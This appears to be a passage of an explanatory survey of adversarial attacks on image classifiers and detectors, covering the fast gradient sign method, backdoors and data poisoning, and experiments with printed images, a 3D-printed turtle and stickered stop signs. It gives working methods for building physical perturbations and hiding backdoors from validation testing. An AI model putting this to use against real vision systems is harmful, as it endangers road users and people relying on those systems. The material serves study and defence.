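# Physical adversarial attacks and neural network backdoors: threats first judged impractical

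## Adversarial examples, backdoors and threat models

An image classifier is a program that assigns a single label, such as "stop sign" or "cat", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure sets their millions of internal numbers using labelled pictures, so nobody has to write their rules by hand. They do very well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make them fail in odd ways. Adversarial machine learning is the study of those failures.

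Much of that study concerns two kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output; the alteration is called a perturbation. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has placed in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, object or phrase, called the trigger. Early work on adversarial examples used digital files. It did not establish whether such attacks would work on a roadside sign or against a company that guards its training data, and some researchers gave specific reasons to think they would not. Later experiments overturned some of those reasons and confirmed others.

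### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers θ, called weights. It takes an image x as a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for every possible label y; the most probable label is its answer. Training the function requires images with known labels and a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and rises steeply as the probability falls toward 0.

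The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that could change, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Training computes the gradient for the weights, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training set.

A toy classifier with three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), decides between "stop sign" and "other sign". It multiplies the pixels by the weights (2, −3, 1), adds the products to get a score s, and converts s into a probability of "stop sign" with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−s). A picture of a stop sign with pixels (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47, so the classifier labels it correctly by a small margin. The slopes of the loss with respect to the three weights are −0.23, −0.15 and −0.19, so raising any of the weights slightly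 would lower the loss. One training step of size 1 changes the weights to (2.23, −2.85, 1.19) and raises the probability to 0.69.

After training, the developer measures the model's accuracy on a validation set of images not used in training. Accuracy on ordinary inputs, with no perturbation or trigger, is called clean accuracy.

### The fast gradient sign method

Training holds the image fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and change the image to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

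$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The symbol ∇ₓJ stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function throws away the size of each slope and keeps its direction, +1 or −1, and ε caps the change to any one pixel. With ε = 0.1 and the original weights, the toy picture changes like this:

| Pixel | Original value | Slope of the loss | Sign | New value |
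|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.76 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +1.13 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.38 | −1 | 0.4 |

The new score is 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. The probability of "stop sign" drops to 0.48, the loss rises to 0.74, and the label flips. The flip depends on the direction of the change. Brightening all three pixels by 0.1 would leave the score unchanged, and of the eight ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.1, only this one flips the label.

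With three pixels the change has to be fairly large. A real image has many more, and small changes add up. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the method shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n while ε stays put. In the toy, m is 2 and n is 3, hence a shift of 0.6. With 3,000 pixels and the same average weight, ε = 0.0001 would give the same shift, far less than the 1/255 step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. (Models with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so this overstates the effect.)

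Their experiments supported this. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a large ε, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. On a colour photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a large network of the time. Training on adversarial examples reduced the neural network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

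Networks clearly fail in this way, but the reason is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply as in the toy model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. This makes the linearity explanation doubtful, although the attack proposed with it works.

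Later methods mostly refine this approach. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the step many times, making a tiny change each time, and clipped the result so that no pixel changed by more than the cap. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can compute the loss for that label and step in the direction that lowers it.

### Backdoors

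In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model itself. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set two conditions that the backdoored model must meet. It must reach the accuracy the user requires on a validation set, or the user will reject it. It must also give a different output from an honestly trained model on any input that contains the trigger.

To see why this is possible, they suggest picturing two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other checks only for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the normal answer whenever the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot deliver that arrangement, because the user specifies the network's structure, but can find weights that make the user's single network do both jobs.

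Attackers usually obtain such weights by poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, so 50 altered images in a set of 10,000 is a rate of 0.5%. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example has a label that looks correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are not the same. Some poisoning only makes a model worse at everything, and an attacker who runs the training can create a backdoor without poisoning by setting the weights directly.

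Adversarial examples are test-time attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. The change must exploit weaknesses the model already has, so the attacker usually computes it from that model or a similar one. A backdoor is a training-time attack, in which the attacker changes the model itself, through its data, code or weights, before it goes into service. Afterwards the attacker needs only the trigger, which they chose in advance and which can be an ordinary object such as a yellow sticky note.

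Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. The attacker therefore needs access at two different times.

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern that causes errors when it appears in a scene. It can look identical to a backdoor trigger, so someone who sees a strange sticker on a sign cannot tell which it is. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes a bull's-eye trigger. When it appeared with a person, the altered model labelled the person "teddy bear"; with any other object it had no effect. The bull's-eye worked because the team had trained the model to respond to it, whereas an optimised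 patch can fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if a defence against adversarial examples were found, because a backdoor uses a neural network's intended ability to recognise a particular feature and respond to it. An adversarial example instead exploits something like a bug.

### Threat models

Whether an attack is practical depends on who the attacker is. A threat model is an explicit set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

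An attacker may want any wrong output or a specific one. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants, so the same experiment can yield a high rate if any wrong output counts and a low rate if only a specific one does.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. At one extreme, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. At the other, a black-box attacker has no access to the internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A black-box attacker can still succeed because an attack built on one model often works on another, which is called transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it and tries that perturbation on the target.

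Physical attacks differ from digital ones in what the attacker can access. In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object in the world, which a sensor then captures as input to the model.

| Case | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Needed at the moment of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a digital file | A wrong label for one image | White-box, or black-box with queries or transfer | Every pixel value that enters the model | The altered file reaches the model unchanged |
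| Placing an object before a camera | A wrong label or a missed object, over many views | As above, plus a rough idea of distances, angles and light | The object's surface or surroundings, but not the camera or its pixels | The object is in view |
| Supplying training data | A chosen error when the trigger appears, normal behaviour otherwise | Often little about the model; some idea of what data the developer collects | A share of the training set, sometimes without control of the labels | An input that contains the trigger |

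A result for one row does not apply to the others. People disagree about how serious these attacks are mostly because they have different rows in mind.

### Reasons to expect failure

Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that all previous work on attacking neural networks had assumed an attacker who can feed data straight into the model. An attacker facing a camera cannot set individual pixels, and nobody yet knew whether adversarial examples would still work when photographed. This was more an open question than an objection anyone had argued at length, and they tested it by photographing printed images. They measured the destruction rate, the share of digital adversarial examples that stop working after being printed and photographed. The rate counts only images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. If there are 100 such images and the model labels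 30 of them correctly in the photographs, the destruction rate is 30%.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that earlier tests had ignored the range of distances and angles from which a camera can view an object. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows and tilts in the image, and a pattern that depends on fine detail at one scale may have no effect at another. They asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact".

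One possible way to account for changing viewing conditions is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, whereas the fast gradient sign method optimises for a single fixed image.

The same group also argued that detectors would be harder to fool than classifiers. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector finds the objects in a scene, draws boxes around them and labels each box. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) held that a detector's need to find its own, rather inaccurate, box would probably disrupt adversarial patterns, and that there was not yet evidence of a physical pattern that could withstand all this. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) partly supported this view, finding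 that perturbations designed for classifiers were not enough against detectors. But by December 2017, three of the group's members, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had already built physical objects that fooled detectors, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

A car may still stop even if its model misreads a stop sign. Lu and colleagues expected a car's controller to decide correctly most of the time because the model would get most video frames right. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that designers must already build cars that cope with a missing stop sign, since signs blow over and detectors miss some of them. It also observed that an attacker could put a bag over the sign, which takes far less expertise than making an adversarial example.

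This is more reassuring if the errors are scattered. A system that averages over frames can tolerate a few unrelated mistakes, but a well-made physical perturbation might produce the same mistake frame after frame. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. The point about the bag is instead that an attacker would have little reason to bother, even though the attack could work.

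Doubts about backdoors begin earlier, with whether an attacker can tamper with the training data. Vassilev and colleagues state in 2025 that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process. They also list real poisoning incidents and warn that someone with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, and Gu and colleagues note that many users therefore hand the job to a cloud provider or download a finished model. Either choice gives an outsider a chance to insert a backdoor without a break-in.

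A backdoor that meets Gu and colleagues' two conditions is designed to pass ordinary testing. The validation set contains images without the trigger, on which the altered model performs as well as the user requires. To catch the backdoor, the developer would have to include the trigger among the test images, but the attacker has kept it secret. Ordinary testing does usually reveal poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, as Vassilev and colleagues say, because the standard accuracy figures fall.

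## Printed images seen through a camera

A digital adversarial example depends on small changes to individual pixels, and a photograph of a printout reproduces none of those pixels exactly. The printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs neighbouring points together and the sensor adds noise. A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”*, introduces an experiment which found that adversarial images could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. The post describes the natural expectation that physical noise would prevent this by interfering with such fine changes.

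### Photographing a printed page

Kurakin and colleagues ran that experiment on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They computed adversarial images in the usual way, without adapting them for a camera. They printed the altered images beside the originals on an office printer, several pairs to a sheet, and photographed each sheet with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. They deliberately left distance and angle uncontrolled, but did not look for extreme ones. A program used QR codes in the four corners of the sheet to find the page in the photograph, straighten it and cut out each picture at its original size. If the program missed any of the codes, the team discarded the photograph, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

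They compared three ways of computing the perturbation, all with the cap ε at 16 or below on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. At these levels, a person sees slight noise at most.

What they call the fast method is the fast gradient sign method. The basic iterative method is its repeated and clipped version, which recomputes the gradient after every small step:

$$X^{adv}_{0} = X, \qquad X^{adv}_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\left\{X^{adv}_{N} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_{N}, y_{true})\right)\right\}$$

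They set the step size α to 1 and took 20 steps for ε = 16. The least-likely-class method runs the same loop towards the label with the lowest probability for the clean image. The classifier might then mistake a dog for an aeroplane, whereas the other two methods might only make it mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on the digital files. At ε = 16, the classifier correctly labeled 1.0% of the images altered by this method, compared with 28.4% for the basic iterative method and 36.3% for the fast method.

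The destruction rate, which the team introduced to measure what the camera did to these images, is in symbols

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}\;C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}}$$

Here C(X, y) is 1 if the classifier gives image X its true label y and 0 if it doesn't, the bar swaps 1 and 0, and T is everything that happens between the file and the cropped photograph. The denominator counts the images that worked as adversarial examples as files, and the numerator counts how many of those the classifier labels correctly after T. A photograph that gets any wrong label therefore counts as a surviving attack, even if the attacker wanted a different one.

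The team photographed 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of method and ε. The table gives the results at the largest and smallest ε they printed.

| Method | ε | Correct labels, perturbed files | Correct labels, photos of perturbed prints | Correct labels, photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
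| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Fast | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% | 82.1% |

The methods rank in the opposite order on photographs than on files. With the fast method at ε = 16, accuracy was almost the same on the files (36.3%) and the photographs (36.4%). About two thirds of the photographs fooled the classifier, and for about a third, the true label was not among its five most probable labels. The least-likely-class method, which was very effective on files, lost most of its effect on photographs.

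Photography itself causes some classification errors, so the photographs of clean prints serve as a baseline. Accuracy on clean photographs was 79.8% in the fast method's batch, which means the perturbation itself lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points. The least-likely-class method lowered it by 11 points at ε = 16 and 3 points at ε = 2. With about a hundred images, the 3-point drop is hard to distinguish from no effect.

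The team also tested an attacker who has the model and can check in advance which images work. They chose 102 images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, with at least 80% confidence in both answers. At ε = 16, the fast method's destruction rate was 5.1% on these images, compared with 12.5% on random ones. The rate for the iterative methods rose instead, from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method, even though the chosen images had fooled the classifier with high confidence as digital files.

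Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler perturbations, in which many pixels have to fit together precisely. This makes sense because each step starts from the picture that the previous steps produced, so the later steps are right only for those exact pixel values, and photographing the picture changes all of them. The fast method computes one direction from the clean image and pushes every pixel as far as the cap allows. This cruder change is less effective per unit of ε, but it depends less on exact values.

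They did not test the explanation directly, but a second experiment fits it. They applied digital changes, one at a time, to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed under 5% of the examples from the fast and basic iterative methods and under 20% from the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative examples. Changing brightness shifts all the pixels together and leaves the pattern between them mostly intact, whereas blur and compression alter neighbouring pixels relative to each other.

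All of these experiments assumed a white-box attacker. The team showed a black-box attack only in a demonstration, where a phone app running a different model recognised a printed picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the perturbed versions. They considered their success rates a lower bound because the attack did not account for the camera, and they expected an attacker who modelled the printing and photographing to do better.

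### Cheques and approaching cars

Some researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the damage that cameras and scanners do. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, considered a bank that reads handwritten amounts on cheques. They printed and scanned an image to see what a scanner does to it, then imitated those effects on MNIST digits with a one-pixel shift, noise, blur, and a slight crop followed by resizing. They started with 10,000 digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, all of which fooled their network. After the combined changes, the network labelled 79.68% of them correctly. Averaging its answers over five slightly different crops of each perturbed digit, without the imitated scanner effects, gave 90.94%. Turning every pixel fully black or fully white, a common step in text recognition, gave 99.24%. They concluded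 that, for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

The result is strong for cheques but harder to extend to other images. The procedure that produced the digits raised ε only until the label flipped, so each digit lay just past the classifier's decision boundary and a small disturbance could easily push it back. An attacker free to use a larger ε would do so. The black-and-white step works because digits are nearly black and white already, but it would ruin a colour photograph of a road. When Graese and colleagues applied the combined changes to 15,000 adversarial ImageNet photographs, 63% regained the correct label. They also excluded attackers who can submit a file directly, since such a file bypasses the scanner.

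They also estimated the risk for a car whose camera might capture a traffic sign 30 times in a second. Assuming the classifier labels each adversarial frame correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, they put the chance of 15 wrong frames out of 30 at about one in a million. (Their formula multiplies 0.1¹⁵ by the number of ways to choose 15 frames out of 30, which gives about 1.6 in ten million.) But frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the sign from nearly the same place. If the classifier gets either all the frames right or all of them wrong, the chance of a wrong majority is 10%. Their estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, for which they gave no evidence.

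In July 2017 Lu and colleagues tested their objection about distances and angles on real stop signs. They drove around and took 180 photographs of the signs with a phone from the passenger window, in varied light. They used the first 100 to compute perturbations against YOLO, a widely used detector, and the last 30 to compute perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves.

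They tried the fast and iterative methods, plus L-BFGS, an optimisation method that searches for a small change to produce a chosen output. For the detector, they chose an output of values near zero, which means it has found nothing. They set ε for the fast method at 51, more than three times the largest value in Kurakin and colleagues' printed images, so that a weak perturbation could not explain a failure. Then they cropped the signs, printed the clean and perturbed versions on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because an A4 print is much smaller than a road sign, they treated these distances as equivalent to a few metres from a real one.

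| Perturbation computed on | Method | Signs detected at 0.5 m | Signs detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (100 signs) | None | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| | Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier (30 signs) | None | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| | Fast | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
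| | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread a perturbed sign only within a small range of distances, and that a running majority vote over its video frames would correct the error. They therefore forecast that adversarial examples might prove a "curiosity" unless someone could build one that worked in most viewing conditions.

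The iterative attack on the detector best supports their interpretation. It cut the detection rate from 65% to 29% at 0.5 m but had almost no effect at 1.5 m. For the detector as a whole, the destruction rates of 82% to 93% at 1.5 m look decisive.

However, the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, and a perturbation cannot hide a sign that the detector already misses. The published rates match 23, 24 and 26 out of 28, so the group seems to have counted only signs whose clean print the detector found at the same distance. That comparison is fair, but it rests on 28 signs near the limit of this detector's ability. If a printed sign fills the width of the page, 1.5 m corresponds to only about 3 to 5 m from a real sign. A detector that misses most ordinary stop signs at that distance would be of little use in a car, and its results are weak evidence about a better detector.

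The detector also found 30% of the same 100 clean signs in the full photographs, 11% after cropping, and 65% after the group printed and photographed them at 0.5 m. Lu and colleagues thought the detector was using the background. Framing alone changed detection more than any of the perturbations did at either distance.

At 0.5 m, where the detector worked better, the iterative perturbation had a destruction rate of 32%, meaning that the detector missed roughly two out of three signs it would otherwise have found. The experiment therefore included a physical attack that worked on a detector at one distance.

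The fast perturbation computed on the classifier goes against the idea that distance protects against attacks. It worked better from further away, with a destruction rate of 70% at 0.5 m and 22% at 1.5 m. The group's explanation was that perturbations computed on the classifier had coarser patterns, which a camera can still resolve at a distance. If so, each pattern has a distance at which it works best, and a sign that fails at 1.5 m may have a pattern unsuited to that distance.

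The sample is tiny, though. Out of 30 signs, 30% is nine and 7% is two, so the 22% is probably two signs out of nine. According to the caption, the group also ran every print through the YOLO detector, including those they computed on the classifier. If so, this row measures transfer from a classifier to a detector, and two signs out of nine are weak evidence for that too.

The group then fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector at two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the perturbed signs, though it called one a sports ball in two frames, which the group attributed to low resolution. It first detected the printed signs, altered or not, from closer than it detected a real one, and the group thought the signs left the frame before the camera was close enough to pick up the perturbation.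 The drive shows that these particular patterns were too fine for that camera, not that physical attacks fail on moving vehicles. Angle could matter too. In the laboratory, the detector consistently labelled a perturbed sign "toilet" from one camera angle at about 20 cm.

Lu and colleagues acknowledged some of these limitations. Their test of the effect of angle was simple, and their attack on the detector was probably weaker because much of it targeted box coordinates and other outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They also remarked that "detector errors are quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". This is a problem for their own majority vote and for the calculation by Graese and colleagues, since both depend on errors that differ from frame to frame.

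A larger gap was that the researchers had computed each perturbation for a single fixed picture. They had good evidence that such perturbations tend to fail when the view changes. They had also asked whether examples built for many views would keep working, and that question was soon settled.

### Expectation over Transformation

*Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a short post published by OpenAI on 17 July 2017, described images that fooled a classifier from varied scales and perspectives. Athalye presented them as a challenge to "a claim from last week" that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because they capture images from many scales and angles. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples can stop working when the scale changes. He had perturbed a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002, which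 adds about half a pixel to the width of a 300-pixel image, restored the label "tabby cat".

His way round this was to stop optimising for one view. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the idea into Expectation over Transformation. The attacker first writes down the range of conditions to average over, such as rotations, sizes, lighting and camera noise. In the form that the team optimised, the objective is

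$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))\right] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Each t is a single transformation, for example "rotate by 10 degrees and darken slightly", and 𝒯 is the full range of transformations, each with a probability. 𝔼 is the average over that range. The first term is the average log-probability of the label the attacker wants. The second is a penalty for visible change. In it, d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, in a colour space where distances roughly match human perception, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

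Nobody can compute the average exactly, because the range contains endless transformations. The method estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations from the range.
2. Apply each one to the current altered image and run the classifier on every result.
3. For each result, compute how the objective would change with each pixel of the altered image before the transformation.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move the image a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
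5. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range, draw new transformations and repeat.

To see what the averaging changes, suppose there are three views and an attacker who wants the label "rifle" has two candidate patterns. Pattern A comes from a method that optimises only for the straight-on view.

| | Probability of "rifle", straight on | Tilted | Further away | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
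| Pattern A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.02 | (−0.01 − 3.00 − 3.91) / 3 = −2.31 |
| Pattern B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | (−0.51 − 0.60 − 0.69) / 3 = −0.60 |

A single-view attack selects A, which is nearly perfect from the front. B scores much higher on the averaged objective, partly because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a pattern that fails completely in one view receives a large penalty.

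The penalty can reverse the choice between A and B. If the average colour distance is 1 for A and 4 for B, then with λ = 0.1 A scores −2.41 and B scores −1.00, so B still wins. With λ = 1, A scores −3.31 and B scores −4.60, so A wins. An attacker who insists on a faint pattern may therefore have to accept one that is less robust.

The same averaging happens at every pixel. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the log-probability of "rifle" at a rate of 0.6 in the straight-on view but lowers it at rates of 0.5 and 0.4 in the other two. An attack that used only the straight-on view would brighten that pixel, but the average slope across all three views is −0.1, so EOT darkens it. Changes that help in only one view tend to cancel, so the changes that add up over many steps are those that help in most views.

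For flat images, the transformations are simple enough that the gradient passes back through them easily. A solid object is harder because the attacker controls its texture (the colours on its surface), while the classifier receives a picture of the object in some pose. The team noticed that, for a fixed pose, every pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. They therefore wrote the rendered view as Mx + b, where x is the texture, the matrix M records which parts of it land where, and b holds the background. They adapted an existing renderer to supply this information and recomputed M and b for each new pose. Each batch had 40 poses, and up to 32 of them could be reused from the previous batch to save time.

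### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, the classifier Kurakin and colleagues had used, but with a stricter measure. They measured the share of views in which the classifier gave a specific wrong label that they had chosen at random beforehand.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested its attack on flat images in simulation, with no printer or camera. The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each altered to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label, under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the altered pictures the target label in 96.4% of the views and the true label in 0.9%. It labeled the unaltered pictures correctly in 70.0% of the views, so the transformations themselves made classification harder, but they did not stop the attack.

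The three-dimensional test, also in simulation, used ten digital models, including a barrel, a sofa, a taxi and a turtle, with 20 random target labels for each. Over 100 random poses per object, the average was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for flat images. A few combinations of object and target barely worked. For one clownfish with the target label "panpipe", the probability of that label was 100% in one sampled pose and 12% or less in three others.

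Then the team printed two of the objects in colour on a commercial 3D printer. The printer reproduced colours inaccurately and inconsistently, so they added random colour errors to the simulation, with stronger changes in lighting and camera noise. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving the camera up and down.

| Printed object | Target label | Photos with the target label | Photos with another wrong label | Photos with a correct label |
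|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labeled unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", and the classifier often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

These figures counter the argument that combining many frames would correct the errors, at least for a classifier and within the range of views tested. The errors were consistent enough that a majority vote over all 100 photographs would have returned "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball.

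Averaging over crops, which had worked so well for Graese and colleagues, also looks weaker as a defence. Athalye and colleagues point out that defences that randomly transform the input are not secure, because an attacker can include those transformations in the range EOT covers. Fixed crops should be no harder to include. Nobody in this exchange tried EOT on black-and-white digits, where the case for safety was strongest.

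### Distance, access and the choice of target

Athalye and colleagues considered their results conclusive evidence of a practical concern for real-world systems. Lu and colleagues had asked whether a robust physical adversarial object could exist, and the results establish that one can. But they cover much less of what an attack on an approaching car would require.

The clearest gap in Athalye and colleagues' tests is distance. For solid objects, they allowed any rotation but varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. For flat images, the scale ran from 0.9 to 1.4, a factor of about 1.6. The two distances in the experiment with A4 prints differed by a factor of 3, and a car that approaches a sign from 50 m to 5 m covers a factor of 10. The July post describes a cat picture that stayed adversarial "at all desired scales", but its text doesn't give the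 range. The turtle therefore only partly answered Lu and colleagues' main point, which was about distance, though it was a thorough answer on angle, which they had barely tested.

An attacker can design for a wider range of transformations, but Athalye and colleagues found that this generally takes a larger perturbation, and that solid objects need larger perturbations than flat images. Some of their examples look identical to the originals and others have noticeable marks. If the cap on visible change is too tight, or the range too wide, no perturbation will work. They give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. The method also gives no guarantee outside the chosen range. Their rough model of printing and lighting happened to be good enough for a turtle photographed in very different light, but they note that an attacker who needs more certainty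 would have to model the conditions more carefully.

The published method also needs white-box access, since every step uses the classifier's gradient. The team computed and tested the perturbation on Inception v3 in every experiment, so the results don't show whether the turtle would have fooled a classifier the team had not seen. Transfer might help an attacker, as it did in the phone demonstration by Kurakin and colleagues, but getting a specific wrong label from a second model from every side is much harder than getting any wrong label from the front.

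Finally, Inception v3 is a classifier, so it didn't have to locate the turtle within a larger scene. In December 2017, Lu and colleagues still thought the distinction between classifiers and detectors mattered. When they fooled two detectors, they called the existence of such examples surprising, and they needed large perturbations.

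## Recognising a cropped sign and finding a sign in a scene

A car's camera records a whole street, so software has to find the stop sign in the image before reading it. In the summer of 2017, two research groups began an unusually direct exchange, lasting about a year, over whether this search protects a car from altered signs.

### Stickers on a real sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worked with full-sized stop signs. They assumed a white-box attacker who can reach the sign but not the car's systems. They trained two classifiers as targets. One covered 17 kinds of US road sign and was 91% accurate. The other covered German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate.

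Their method has the same core as EOT, because it averages the loss over many views. But the team doubted that simulated views capture every physical effect, so they also photographed real signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and then added simulated crops and brightness changes. The objective is

$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\; \lambda\,\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p \;+\; \text{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

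Here δ is the perturbation, f_θ the classifier and y\* the label the attacker wants, for example "Speed Limit 45". The first term, with weight λ, penalises large changes. The last term is the average loss for the label y\* over the pictures x_i in the collection X^V. The function T_i turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each picture, so the stickers lean left if the sign does.

The mask M_x is a grid with 1 wherever a sticker will go and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the perturbation by the mask removes any change outside the stickers, so the attack cannot rely on the background. To place the stickers, the team first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing only a few pixels. The changes were concentrated where the classifier was most sensitive. The team placed the mask there, made it look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore,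 and ran the optimisation again.

NPS is a non-printability score, which the team took from earlier work on face recognition:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \;\prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

For each colour p̂ in the perturbation, the non-printability score multiplies the distances to all the colours P that the printer can produce. If p̂ matches one exactly, the product is zero. Suppose a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1). Mid-grey (0.5) then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a very light grey (0.9) scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and white scores 0. Minimising the sum of these products pushes the design towards colours the printer can reproduce.

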